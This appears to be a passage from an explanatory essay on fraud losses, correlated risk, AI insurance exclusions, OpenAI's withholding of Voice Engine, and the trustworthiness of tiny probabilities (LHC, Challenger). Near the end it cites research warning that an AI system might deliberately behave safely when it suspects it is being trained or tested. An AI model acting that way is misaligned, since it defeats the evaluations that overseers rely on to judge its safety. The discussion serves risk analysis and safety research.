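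Haque's 2026 investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *Generative AI turns identity theft into an industrial-scale operation*, found AI in use at most stages of identity theft. Programs search criminal marketplaces for personal data, check which details are still usable, fill in applications to many institutions at once and produce fake identity documents. AI agents can also carry out several of these steps in sequence. A student aid employee told Haque that submitting so many applications so quickly would be nearly impossible without AI. Michael Bruemmer of the credit bureau Experian said that AI played a part in 40% of the 5,000 data breaches his team handled in a year. That part could be anything from one machine-written email to a whole attack, so the figure does not measure how much AI added.

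Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations within about a month and threaten to publish it. The targets included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent helped find weak systems, collect passwords, sort the stolen records, work out how much each victim could pay and write the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. This was extortion rather than identity theft, but the records included the medical, financial and government details that identity thieves need. Other criminals in the same report used Claude to analyse stolen data, run a shop for stolen credit cards and build a service that sold false identities. Anthropic can see misuse of its product better than outsiders can, but it could not observe how much these people would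 have stolen without Claude.

AI also makes it profitable to rob people who have less money. If an attempt on one person costs a thief c and works with probability s, it pays when the prize is greater than c/s. Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, considers targeted phishing, in which a criminal studies someone and then poses as their bank, boss or friend. A person may need hours or days for each victim, which costs hundreds of dollars. At $200 an attempt and one success in a hundred, the prize must exceed $20,000. If a model can do the same work for $2 at the same success rate, the threshold falls to $200. A model no more persuasive than a human fraudster could therefore put at risk millions of people whom criminals previously had no reason to target.

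### What victims report losing

The FBI and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, both publish the losses that victims report. For 2025 the FBI counted 1,008,597 complaints about internet crime and nearly $21 billion in losses, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. It also counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) puts these at 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses.

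Investment scams made up $632 million of that, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, which leaves $261 million for every other kind of AI-assisted crime. The FBI's entire identity theft category, with or without AI, came to only $186 million, according to Incode, a company that sells identity checks. The FBI warned that its AI figures may be too low, which seems likely because victims often cannot tell whether they were dealing with a machine.

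The FTC received 3 million fraud reports for 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, according to Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026). It also received more than 1.3 million reports of identity theft, most often involving credit cards, as Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025* notes. Adding the FTC's total to the FBI's would probably count some losses twice because, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, the FTC's database draws on nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies.

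Much larger figures also circulate, but they are estimates or forecasts. The Consumer Federation of America adjusts the FBI's data to account for victims who never complain. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports the federation's estimates for 2025 as $148.2 billion for all online crime and $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. Both are about seven times the FBI's figures, so the AI estimate appears to rest on the same multiplier rather than separate evidence about AI. The FTC's own adjustment for 2024 used a multiplier of about sixteen, turning $12.5 billion of reported losses into $196 billion, according to *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* (2026). Axios' *AI is reinventing crime and cops aren't ready* cites a widely quoted forecast by the consultancy Deloitte that generative AI fraud will reach $40 billion a year by 2027, which is 45 times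 the AI-related losses the FBI counted for 2025.

| US losses | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| All internet crime, 2025 (FBI) | Nearly $21 billion | Reported by victims |
| AI-related complaints, 2025 (FBI) | $893 million | Reported by victims |
| Identity theft, 2025 (FBI) | $186 million | Reported by victims |
| All fraud, 2025 (FTC) | $15.9 billion | Reported by victims |
| AI-enabled fraud, 2025 (Consumer Federation of America) | $6.3 billion | Estimate, adjusted for under-reporting |
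| Generative AI fraud, 2027 (Deloitte) | $40 billion | Forecast |

The loss per attempt can be very small. California's community colleges received 1.2 million fraudulent applications in 2024 and lost at least $11.1 million in aid that they could not recover, or about $9 per application, according to MarketBeat's *How scammers are using AI to steal college financial aid*. Some individuals lose far more. The Identity Theft Resource Center (2026), a charity for victims, says 35% of the victims in its research lost over $10,000, though people known to such a charity may have lost more than most victims.

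### A million accounts

Suppose a bank has one million accounts, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1,000 to fraud. The expected annual loss is $10 per account, or $10 million in total, so an identity check that stopped all of this fraud would be worth up to $10 million a year. The bank can measure the 1% rate directly because it sees about 190 cases a week. If thieves got a better tool and the rate doubled, the bank would notice within a week or two.

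Planning by the worst case would be absurd here. Each account can lose at most $1,000, so a maximin planner would pay $999 per account for the check. The bank would then spend $999 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million.

If the accounts' losses are independent, meaning that a fraud on one makes a fraud on another no more likely, the bank's total loss will vary little from year to year. The number of victims averages 10,000, with a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 99.5, which corresponds to $99,500 in losses. In 99.7% of years, the total will be within three standard deviations of the average, between $9.7 million and $10.3 million.

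Now suppose that all the accounts rely on one identity check. Each year there is a 1% chance that someone finds a way round it, in which case every account loses $1,000. Each customer still has a 1% chance of losing $1,000, and the bank's expected loss is still $10 million. But the bank now has a 1% chance each year of losing $1 billion, and otherwise loses nothing.

| | Independent losses | One shared check |
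|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Worst case | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Standard deviation | $99,500 | $99.5 million |
| Chance of losing more than $11 million | Practically zero | 1% |

The worst case is the same in both columns, because a million independent thefts could in principle all succeed in the same year, though the chance of that is one in 10^2,000,000. So neither the expected loss nor the potential loss distinguishes the two banks. The managers of the bank in danger can see the danger only by asking whether its losses share a cause.

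The shared cause does not have to be strong. If ρ is the correlation between any two accounts (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always fail together), the standard deviation of the total is

L√(Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]),

where N is the number of accounts, p the chance of a loss on each and L its size. A correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation from $99,500 to $9.95 million, about as large as the expected loss itself. With independent losses, a bigger bank has a steadier average. With a correlation of 0.01, it could double its customers again and again and the typical swing would still be about as large as the average.

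As with trading systems, a clean record is little evidence that identity checks have no shared weakness. A check with a 1% chance each year of failing for everyone has an 82% chance of going 20 years without such a failure.

A single weakness can expose many organisations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who broke into one software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another case, a criminal reached thousands of organisations through a single supplier. These were data thefts, not failures of identity checks, but they affected organisations whose only connection was the software they bought. Identity checks may be weakening too. ACAMS, an association of financial crime specialists, quotes the view that identification by documents is becoming "essentially useless". If that is right, every institution that accepts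 a picture of a driving licence shares the weakness.

### What an insurer can carry

An insurer that covers the million independent accounts needs little money beyond the premiums. Suppose it keeps $11 million available for claims, ten standard deviations above the average, and its investors want an expected return of 5% a year above the safe rate on any money they could lose. Ignoring running costs, it can charge $10.05 per account.

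For the shared check, the insurer must have $1 billion available. If premiums bring in P million dollars, investors have to supply the other 1,000 − P, and they will want 5% on it:

P − 10 = 0.05 × (1,000 − P).

Each account would have to pay about $57 for cover against an expected loss of $10. Customers would probably refuse, since their own risk is still a 1% chance of losing $1,000. If the insurer charged $10.05 and did not raise the capital, it would look very profitable in most years and go bankrupt after the first bad one.

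Insurers carry billion-dollar risks, such as hurricanes and large fires, by spreading them further. If a hundred banks each had a different shared check, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) could cover them all. About one check would fail each year on average, and $4 billion, or $40 million per bank instead of $1 billion, would cover the losses in all but one year in about 290. But if all hundred banks bought their check from the same supplier, there would be a 1% chance of losing $100 billion, with no other banks to spread the loss over.

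This risk matters to insurers beyond banking because many companies now build on the same few AI models. Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* contrasts natural disasters such as storms, which are limited in place and time, with a flaw in a popular model, which could cause losses across industries and countries at once.

### The AI exclusions

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, the insurers feared billions of dollars in liability claims. AIG told regulators in Illinois that generative AI was a wide-ranging technology and that claims would probably increase. The law firm Fenwick says insurers cite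 the opacity of AI systems, the difficulty of modelling losses and the possibility of very large-scale harm.

These exclusions mostly concern businesses that might be sued over their use of AI, not victims of identity theft, but they show how insurers respond when they suspect that losses are correlated. The fullest account is *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. It quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who said that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". According to the Marketing AI Institute, the insurer Chubb agreed to cover some AI risks but not "widespread" incidents, in which one model's failure affects many clients.

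But correlation cannot be the whole explanation, because WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude any claim that involves the "actual or alleged use" of AI, even a small claim against a single firm. The Geneva Association (2026), the insurance industry's research body, tested generative AI against nine traditional criteria for an insurable risk. It found the most serious problems with the maximum possible loss, the average loss and the fact that customers know more about their AI systems than insurers do.

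Insurers struggle to estimate the average loss because they have few claims to learn from, and those claims vary enormously. CSIS notes that a chatbot's wrong answer cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, while Google has faced a $110 million defamation claim over its AI-written summaries. Insurers may also be unable to see how a firm uses AI. They then have to charge careful and careless firms the same, and the careless ones will be the most eager to buy.

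In April 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that regulators had approved more than 80% of the insurers' requests to exclude AI. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (LaPorte, 2026) reports that by July carriers in all 50 states had won such approval. But AIG says it has no current plans to use its approval. CSIS assumes that most existing policies still cover AI, and expects that to change as firms renew.

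Some specialist insurers are instead offering AI cover. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. According to CSIS, the highest limits on such policies are $25 million to $50 million per customer. Like position limits in trading, these limits cap the insurer's loss on each customer without requiring anyone to know its probability. But a thousand policies with a $25 million limit could still cost an insurer $25 billion if one model failed for every customer. Chubb avoids that risk by excluding widespread incidents, which leaves its customers to bear it.

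Those customers most want protection from large losses. The Geneva Association surveyed businesses in six countries and found that severe AI failures increased a firm's interest in insurance, while frequent minor ones did not necessarily. This is sensible, since a firm can pay for small losses out of its income, but insurers are least able to sell cover for large losses.

CSIS suggests that the government should backstop the largest correlated losses, as it does for nuclear accidents and terrorism, and that independent bodies should inspect firms' AI systems. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, also argues that insurers should encourage good practice instead of excluding AI. Inspections would help insurers tell careful firms from careless ones, but they would do less to address a flaw in a model that both use. Insurers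 would have to rely on scenarios for that risk because they have no past claims to count.

### OpenAI's decision to hold back Voice Engine

A developer can try to prevent losses of this kind by not releasing a tool. In late 2022 OpenAI built Voice Engine, a model that imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI used the model for the preset voices in ChatGPT and let a few partners clone voices with it. In March 2024 the company announced that it would not release the tool widely for the time being, and gave its reasons in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024).

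OpenAI feared that people would use cloned voices to impersonate others, particularly in an election year. Authorities in New Hampshire were then investigating robocalls to thousands of voters that used an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI gave neither a probability nor an amount for the loss, but it urged banks to stop using customers' voices to confirm their identity. This recommendation addresses a shared weakness, because a bank that identifies customers by voice uses the same check for all of them, and a good cloning tool might defeat it for any of them.

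The benefits forgone were substantial for some people. One partner used Voice Engine to train community health workers in Swahili and in Sheng, an informal language popular in Kenya. Another gave people who cannot speak a choice of natural voices. A young patient in Rhode Island had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, and doctors at a hospital group there restored her voice using the soundtrack of a video she had made for a school project.

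Whether withholding the tool protected anybody depends on what criminals could use instead. Fortune reported at the time that several startups already sold voice cloning. In the cost-loss model, these rivals reduced e, the share of the loss that a safeguard averts. Suppose the forgone benefits were worth $5 million and the possible loss was $1 billion. If withholding the tool averted all of the loss, the break-even probability would be 0.5%. If nine criminals in ten would have used another tool, it would be 5%. A 1% chance of the loss would therefore justify withholding the tool in the first case but not in the second.

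Even this may overstate the benefit of withholding a tool when the target is a bank's voice check. Criminals need only one tool that can beat the check, so withholding OpenAI's makes little difference if a rival's works. Removing the check protects against every tool. OpenAI's advice to banks probably did more good than its own restraint, although the restraint may have drawn attention to the advice. By 2025 the FBI was listing voice clones among scammers' methods, so the restriction did not stop the crime, but nobody knows how much more of it there would have been if a company with OpenAI's reach had made cloning cheap and easy for everyone.

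A better argument for the decision is that OpenAI could reverse it by releasing the tool later, once it had tried out its safeguards. Release would have been partly reversible too, because Voice Engine ran on OpenAI's own computers and the company could have switched it off. Only the fraud committed in the meantime would have been permanent. The case for waiting would be stronger for a model that people could download and keep, or for one with abilities that nobody else could offer, as a developer might believe of a model with exceptional hacking ability.

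The tool was still not widely available in June 2024, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), and BGR found it unreleased more than a year after the announcement. OpenAI has since opened a similar service to more customers. Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, announced "broader access" to custom voices, but only for eligible customers. OpenAI's current instructions also require the speaker to record a set consent phrase in a voice that matches the sample.

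This looks better than either a ban or unrestricted access, because it hinders impostors more than honest users. However, the system rejects any departure from the scripted phrase, and a patient who has already lost her speech cannot read it aloud. Unless OpenAI makes exceptions, the rule excludes some of the people who would benefit most.

### Refunds and better defences

A sceptic might argue that automated identity theft matters less than it seems, because banks refund fraud and institutions learn to stop it. This is partly right. The most common type of identity theft reported to the FTC involves credit cards, and card companies commonly refund unauthorised charges. California's community colleges have also brought in an AI system to detect fake students, according to Fortune (2025), and the credit bureau TransUnion uses automated checks to spot AI-generated selfies.

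A refund moves a loss from the victim to a bank, a shop or the taxpayer, who then has to recover it from someone else. Refunds are also usually available only if the victim did not send the money herself. The FTC (2026) describes scams in which a fake security alert persuades people to move their savings to "protect" them, and says that victims' losses are often limited only by how much they have. The Spokesman-Review reports a sharp increase in the number of people who lost $100,000 or more. Losing $100,000 would nearly ruin someone with $110,000 saved for retirement. On the logarithmic scale of the first section, that loss is about 2.6 times as bad as the same total spread across a hundred such people, each losing $1,000.

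A refund also does not give people back their time. In a second report, Fortune (2025) describes victims who spent months calling colleges, loan companies and the federal aid office to clear debts that thieves had taken out in their names. One woman, Heather Brady, had over $9,000 of these loans. Fake students also filled courses, so real students could not get into classes they needed to graduate. These students lost no money that a bank could refund, and the FBI's totals do not include delays to their degrees.

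Better defences also have drawbacks. In June 2025 the US Education Department began requiring a government identity document from some first-time applicants for student aid, which affected about 125,000 people, nearly all of them presumably honest. In *Data selves and identity theft in the age of AI*, Gorichanaz (2025) describes an arms race between criminals and law enforcement in which ordinary users are often powerless. Adaptation may also turn independent losses into correlated ones. If every college and bank responds to small frauds by buying the best detector, those frauds will become rarer, but all the colleges and banks will depend on the same detector.

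Refunds could then fail too, since they depend on most customers not needing one at the same time. A bank with $300 million of capital can easily refund 10,000 customers $1,000 each in a year, but it cannot do the same for a million customers, because that would cost $1 billion.

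## The Large Hadron Collider and the reliability of very small probabilities

A bank can measure its fraud rate by counting last month's cases, but the probability that a physics experiment will destroy the Earth has to come from an argument, because there are no past cases to count. Physicists made such arguments for two particle colliders. Some critics agreed that a disaster was very unlikely but questioned how far to trust a tiny probability when the reasoning behind it may contain a mistake. Developers of AI tools face the same question when they estimate the probability of a disaster at one in a million or less.

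### The colliders and the safety reports

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, then built the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, which mainly collides protons. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) traces public fears about the colliders to 1999, when Walter Wagner suggested in a letter to a magazine that RHIC might create a black hole. Physics World reported that Wagner and a colleague later sued in Hawaii to stop the LHC.

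The other main fear concerned *strangelets*, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes how a negatively charged strangelet might do harm. It would attract a positively charged nucleus, absorb it, perhaps become negative again and absorb another. Once it weighed about 0.3 billionths of a gram, it would sink to the centre of the Earth, where it might keep growing until all that remained of the planet was a ball about 100 metres in radius. A positive strangelet would be harmless, and theory suggests that any stable ones would be positive.

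*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) gives CERN's main safety argument, which relies on cosmic rays, fast particles from space. About 250,000 cosmic rays hit the Earth every second with at least the energy of an LHC collision, or more than 3 × 10²² since the planet formed. The LHC was due to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two main detectors. Cosmic rays have therefore already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth.

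This argument has a gap. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so anything the collision creates flies off at high speed and may pass straight through the Earth. Two beams meeting head-on could create something slow enough to stay inside the Earth.

Ellis and colleagues fill the gap for black holes in several steps. Under Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC cannot make black holes, though it might if space has extra dimensions. Any that did appear should evaporate at once by giving off Hawking radiation, which most physicists accept but no experiment has detected. If they did not evaporate, most would carry an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made charged black holes too, and the Earth would have stopped them without being harmed. Dense stars such as white dwarfs would have stopped even stable black holes with no charge, which would then have destroyed the stars, yet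 astronomers can still see such stars. Ellis and colleagues also consider strangelets, and compare making one in such hot collisions to making an ice cube in a furnace.

Physicists who reviewed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat". Outside scientists fully endorsed this conclusion in the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*.

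### Bounds and expected deaths

Ellis and colleagues gave no probability of disaster, but physicists who studied RHIC had given one. Dar and colleagues avoided the problem of speed by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of those collisions would produce slow strangelets, which would end up in new stars and blow them up. Astronomers see so few exploding stars that Dar and colleagues put the risk from RHIC at no more than 2 in a billion per year, and they concluded that the machine could run safely for 500 million years.

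Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that this does not follow. Over 500 million years, a risk of 2 in a billion per year adds up to one expected catastrophe. Even over RHIC's planned ten years, the upper limit on the risk was 2 in 100 million, which allows up to 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. Kent thought nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

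In the first version of *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Brookhaven's reviewers used the survival of the Moon to derive upper limits on the probability of disaster. They wrote that one of these limits, about 1 in 10,000, still left "a comfortable margin of error", although it allows 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent criticised the remark, they withdrew it and relied on the theoretical arguments.

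All these figures are upper bounds. The true risk may be far lower, and Kent says it is exactly zero if current theory is right. He advised asking whether one would go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound allows, because the bound alone does not rule out any risk up to that level.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made a more general objection. Experts who calculate the probability of a disaster are really calculating it on the assumption that their argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

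P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

The experts supply only P(X|A), the probability of disaster if they are right. Suppose they put it at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. The probability of disaster is then

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the expected deaths rise from 6.5 to about 6,500.

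Nearly all of this risk comes from the second term. Even if the experts refined their estimate to one in a trillion, or declared the disaster impossible, the total would still be about one in a million. They could reduce the total only by making a flaw in their argument less likely, or by finding reasons to expect safety even if the argument fails.

To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory (T), its model (M) and its calculations (C). The argument is sound if the theory and the model are adequate and the calculations are correct, so

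P(A) = P(T) P(M|T) P(C).

Lord Kelvin wrongly estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because his theory was incomplete. Nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation mistake, in which one program used imperial units and another used metric ones.

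Ord and colleagues cite error rates from several fields. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggests they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1–2% of cases. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Ord and colleagues think it is reasonable to guess that risk analysts make a mistake in one simple calculation in a thousand. The strangelet argument by Dar and colleagues takes about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere in the argument. At 1 in 1,000 per step, the chance would be 3%.

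These rates are only a rough guide, because none of them comes from particle physics and many mistakes do no harm. CERN's *The safety of the LHC*, a summary for the public, says nature has repeated the LHC programme on Earth about a million times, ten times the figure in the full report. In 2015 Kent corrected his own paper, in which he had accidentally doubled one of the Brookhaven bounds. Neither mistake affects anyone's conclusion. Counting such mistakes as flaws raises P(not A) but correspondingly lowers P(X|not A).

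### A flaw in the safety case, and in its repair

Ord and colleagues had a better example from the colliders themselves. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that the Earth's survival is biased evidence about the risk of such disasters, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has escaped so far, however common the disasters are.

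The bias does not affect the evidence about every kind of disaster. Astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had consumed Mars. But some physicists have speculated that a collision could tip the vacuum into a more stable state, and that the change would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could observe it happening elsewhere and survive.

Tegmark and Bostrom reasoned that if natural disasters often destroyed planets, most civilisations would arise early in the universe's history. The Earth, however, formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they inferred that such disasters strike a given planet at most about once in a billion years. They assumed that accelerators are at least a thousand times less likely than nature to cause one, so they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

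Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, replied that the repair contained a fundamental error. A black hole that drifts through a region before a planet forms there does not stop the planet from forming. Planets that form late are therefore as likely as early ones to last long enough to produce observers, so the Earth's age is not evidence of how common disasters are. This objection seems weaker for a change in the vacuum, which would leave nowhere for later planets to form. But Kent also noted that, on cautious assumptions, accelerators might be only ten times less likely than nature to cause a disaster, which would raise the bound a hundredfold.

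### How far the objection goes

Ord and colleagues used their formula to work out what the LHC's defenders would have to believe. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, the second term, P(X|not A) P(not A), must be below 1,000 divided by the world population of 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in 10 million. If only 1 in 10,000 arguments this careful has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume so low a figure without further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be treated as final.

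The formula is hard to dispute, but applying it requires a guess at P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A flaw in the argument would not mean that the Earth is in danger. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee listed what a dangerous black hole would require. Gravity would have to become strong at LHC energies, Hawking radiation and the other reasons for decay would have to fail, and the process by which a black hole loses its charge would have to keep working. If each of these has a 1% chance even when the safety argument is flawed, and they are independent, then P(X|not A) is one in a million, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw gives 0.65 expected deaths. If P(X|not A) is 10%, the same chance of a flaw gives 65,000. Ord and colleagues called their numbers illustrative and admitted that nobody has much idea of this probability. Their argument shows that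 the report left a gap, but it cannot show that the LHC was too dangerous to run.

The correction also matters only for very low estimates. Tool A in the first section had a 60% chance of causing a loss. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that this figure rests on a mistake, the true probability is between 59.94% and 60.04%, and no decision would change. An estimate of one in a billion can barely fall, but the same correction could raise it many times over. So stated probabilities deserve the least trust for the tools that seem least likely to fail, which are also the tools for which people most want to plan by potential loss.

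Independent arguments reduce the uncertainty added by the chance that any one argument is flawed. If two unrelated arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Ord and colleagues praise the study behind CERN's black hole analysis for this reason, since each of its steps is meant to hold even if the previous one fails. But if there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all the steps share one mistake, adding more steps cannot bring the chance that they all fail below 1 in 10,000.

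A shared assumption can sometimes strengthen a safety argument. Hawking radiation and the loss of charge depend on much the same physics, so if physicists are wrong about one, they are probably wrong about the other. In that case the black holes would stay charged, and the Earth has already survived any charged black holes.

Ord and colleagues concede that their own argument may also be flawed. Even a reader who thinks there is a 90% chance that it is, and so gives the reported figure of one in a billion a 90% chance of being the right one to use, ends up with an estimate of about one in ten million. Whether a probability can be too small to count at all is a separate dispute, illustrated by a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging.

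### The Challenger estimates

The space shuttle *Challenger* was lost with its crew of seven in January 1986, on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official investigation, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25.

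Managers took past success as evidence of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several flights. In a test, a seal had failed only when the erosion was three times as deep, so officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, and that the erosion was a sign that nobody understood how they behaved. One of the seals failed on *Challenger*.

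The 24 safe flights did little to show whose estimate was right. The chance of that record was 79% under the engineers' estimate and 99.98% under the managers'. A manager who thought the engineers' figure had only a 10% chance of being correct should have put the risk at about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the official figure.

Even the engineers were probably too optimistic. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports a later NASA estimate that the first shuttle flight had a 1 in 12 chance of killing its crew. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk did not fall much over the first 25 flights. If it stayed near 1 in 12, NASA had about a 12% chance of completing 24 flights without losing a crew.

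Benjamin and colleagues also compared careful risk assessments with what happened. Just before *Challenger*, the true risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have predicted. Nuclear reactors have melted down about once in every 5,000 years of operation, four times the rate predicted in a well-known American study. These errors are much smaller than the thousandfold error in Ord and colleagues' example, but the predicted risks were also far higher than one in a billion. The reactor study's estimate was too low by about 1.5 in 10,000 per year. Adding that much to a prediction of 1 in 20,000 only quadruples it, but adding the same amount to a much smaller prediction would multiply it many more times.

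### What a test without failures can show

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, compares the *Challenger* estimates with the debate over catastrophic risk from AI. Some people object that engineers had objective probabilities for the shuttle and nobody has them for AI. Price, a philosopher, replies that this is a difference of degree, because NASA had no large trials to draw on either. AI developers can run many more tests than NASA could, so it is worth working out what those tests can prove.

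Suppose a tool fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. It gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were higher, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call the solution a 95% upper bound on p.

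| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on p | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12% | The shuttle before *Challenger* |
| 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | Break-even probability for tool B's safeguard |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | NASA managers' figure |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | Airline accidents per flight, Price's crude upper limit for species-threatening AI |

Kent notes that if the risk were as high as the Brookhaven reviewers' bounds allow, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is poor evidence against a risk of that size. A bound with 95% confidence would be three times higher. The colliders' safe operation is even weaker evidence, because if the LHC had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the Earth, the Earth would still have a 99.9999% chance of surviving. The LHC's measurements are more informative because they test the safety argument.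 CERN reports that the first data from the LHC's heavy-ion collisions confirmed the main assumptions behind the case against strangelets.

For an AI tool, the 3/n rule often sets the upper bound on the failure rate too low, because it assumes independent trials and a thousand rewordings of one request are not independent. The bound is also per use, so even a low failure rate can mean many failures for a popular tool. A tool that passes 30,000 tests may still fail once in 10,000 tasks, which would be 100 failures a day if it handles a million tasks daily.

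The larger difficulty is that the test may not resemble real use. Suppose engineers run tool B, which routes payments between banks, through 300,000 simulated years without a failure. They take the upper bound of 1 in 100,000 as their estimate and, as in the first section, decide against the $10 million safeguard. But suppose there is a 5% chance that the simulation leaves out something important, and that the tool's yearly chance of failure is then 1 in 100. The overall probability is

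(0.95 × 0.00001) + (0.05 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0005,

or about 1 in 2,000. The expected loss is about $25 million a year, and the safeguard is worth buying. A billion more simulated years would make no useful difference, because they would shrink only the first term. Unless the engineers have some separate reason to think the tool safe when the test misleads them, they cannot claim a probability far below the test's own chance of being misleading.

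Tests of a capable AI system can mislead in a way that rocket tests cannot. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, warns that a system might deliberately avoid harmful actions when it suspects that it is in training. Even without deception, billions of sampled inputs might not include one that leads to a catastrophe. The researchers therefore want to estimate the risk from a model's internal structure. If a catastrophe required 20 internal features to be active together, and each was independently active on 1 input in 100, the probability would be (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

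That figure needs the same correction as the physicists' bounds. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that a single cause switched on all 20 features for 1 input in 100, the probability would be at least 10⁻⁸. The researchers say that their estimates don't have to be exact to be useful, since a system that sometimes chooses to do harm should show a much higher risk than one that could do harm only by accident. When they wrote, their methods had not yet outperformed existing ways of sampling rare events.

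Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the work independently and that one team look for flaws in another's assessment. Kent would also involve experts with no stake in the outcome. The same reasoning supports outside review of companies' claims that their models are low-risk. For tool B, a second team could build a different simulator. If each simulator had an independent 5% chance of being misleading, both would be misleading 0.25% of the time. Two clean results would then reduce the probability of failure to about 1 in 29,000, well below the break-even point, so the owner could do without the safeguard. If the second team used the first team's assumptions about how banks behave, its result would add very little.

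## Pascal's mugging and the limits of weighing by loss

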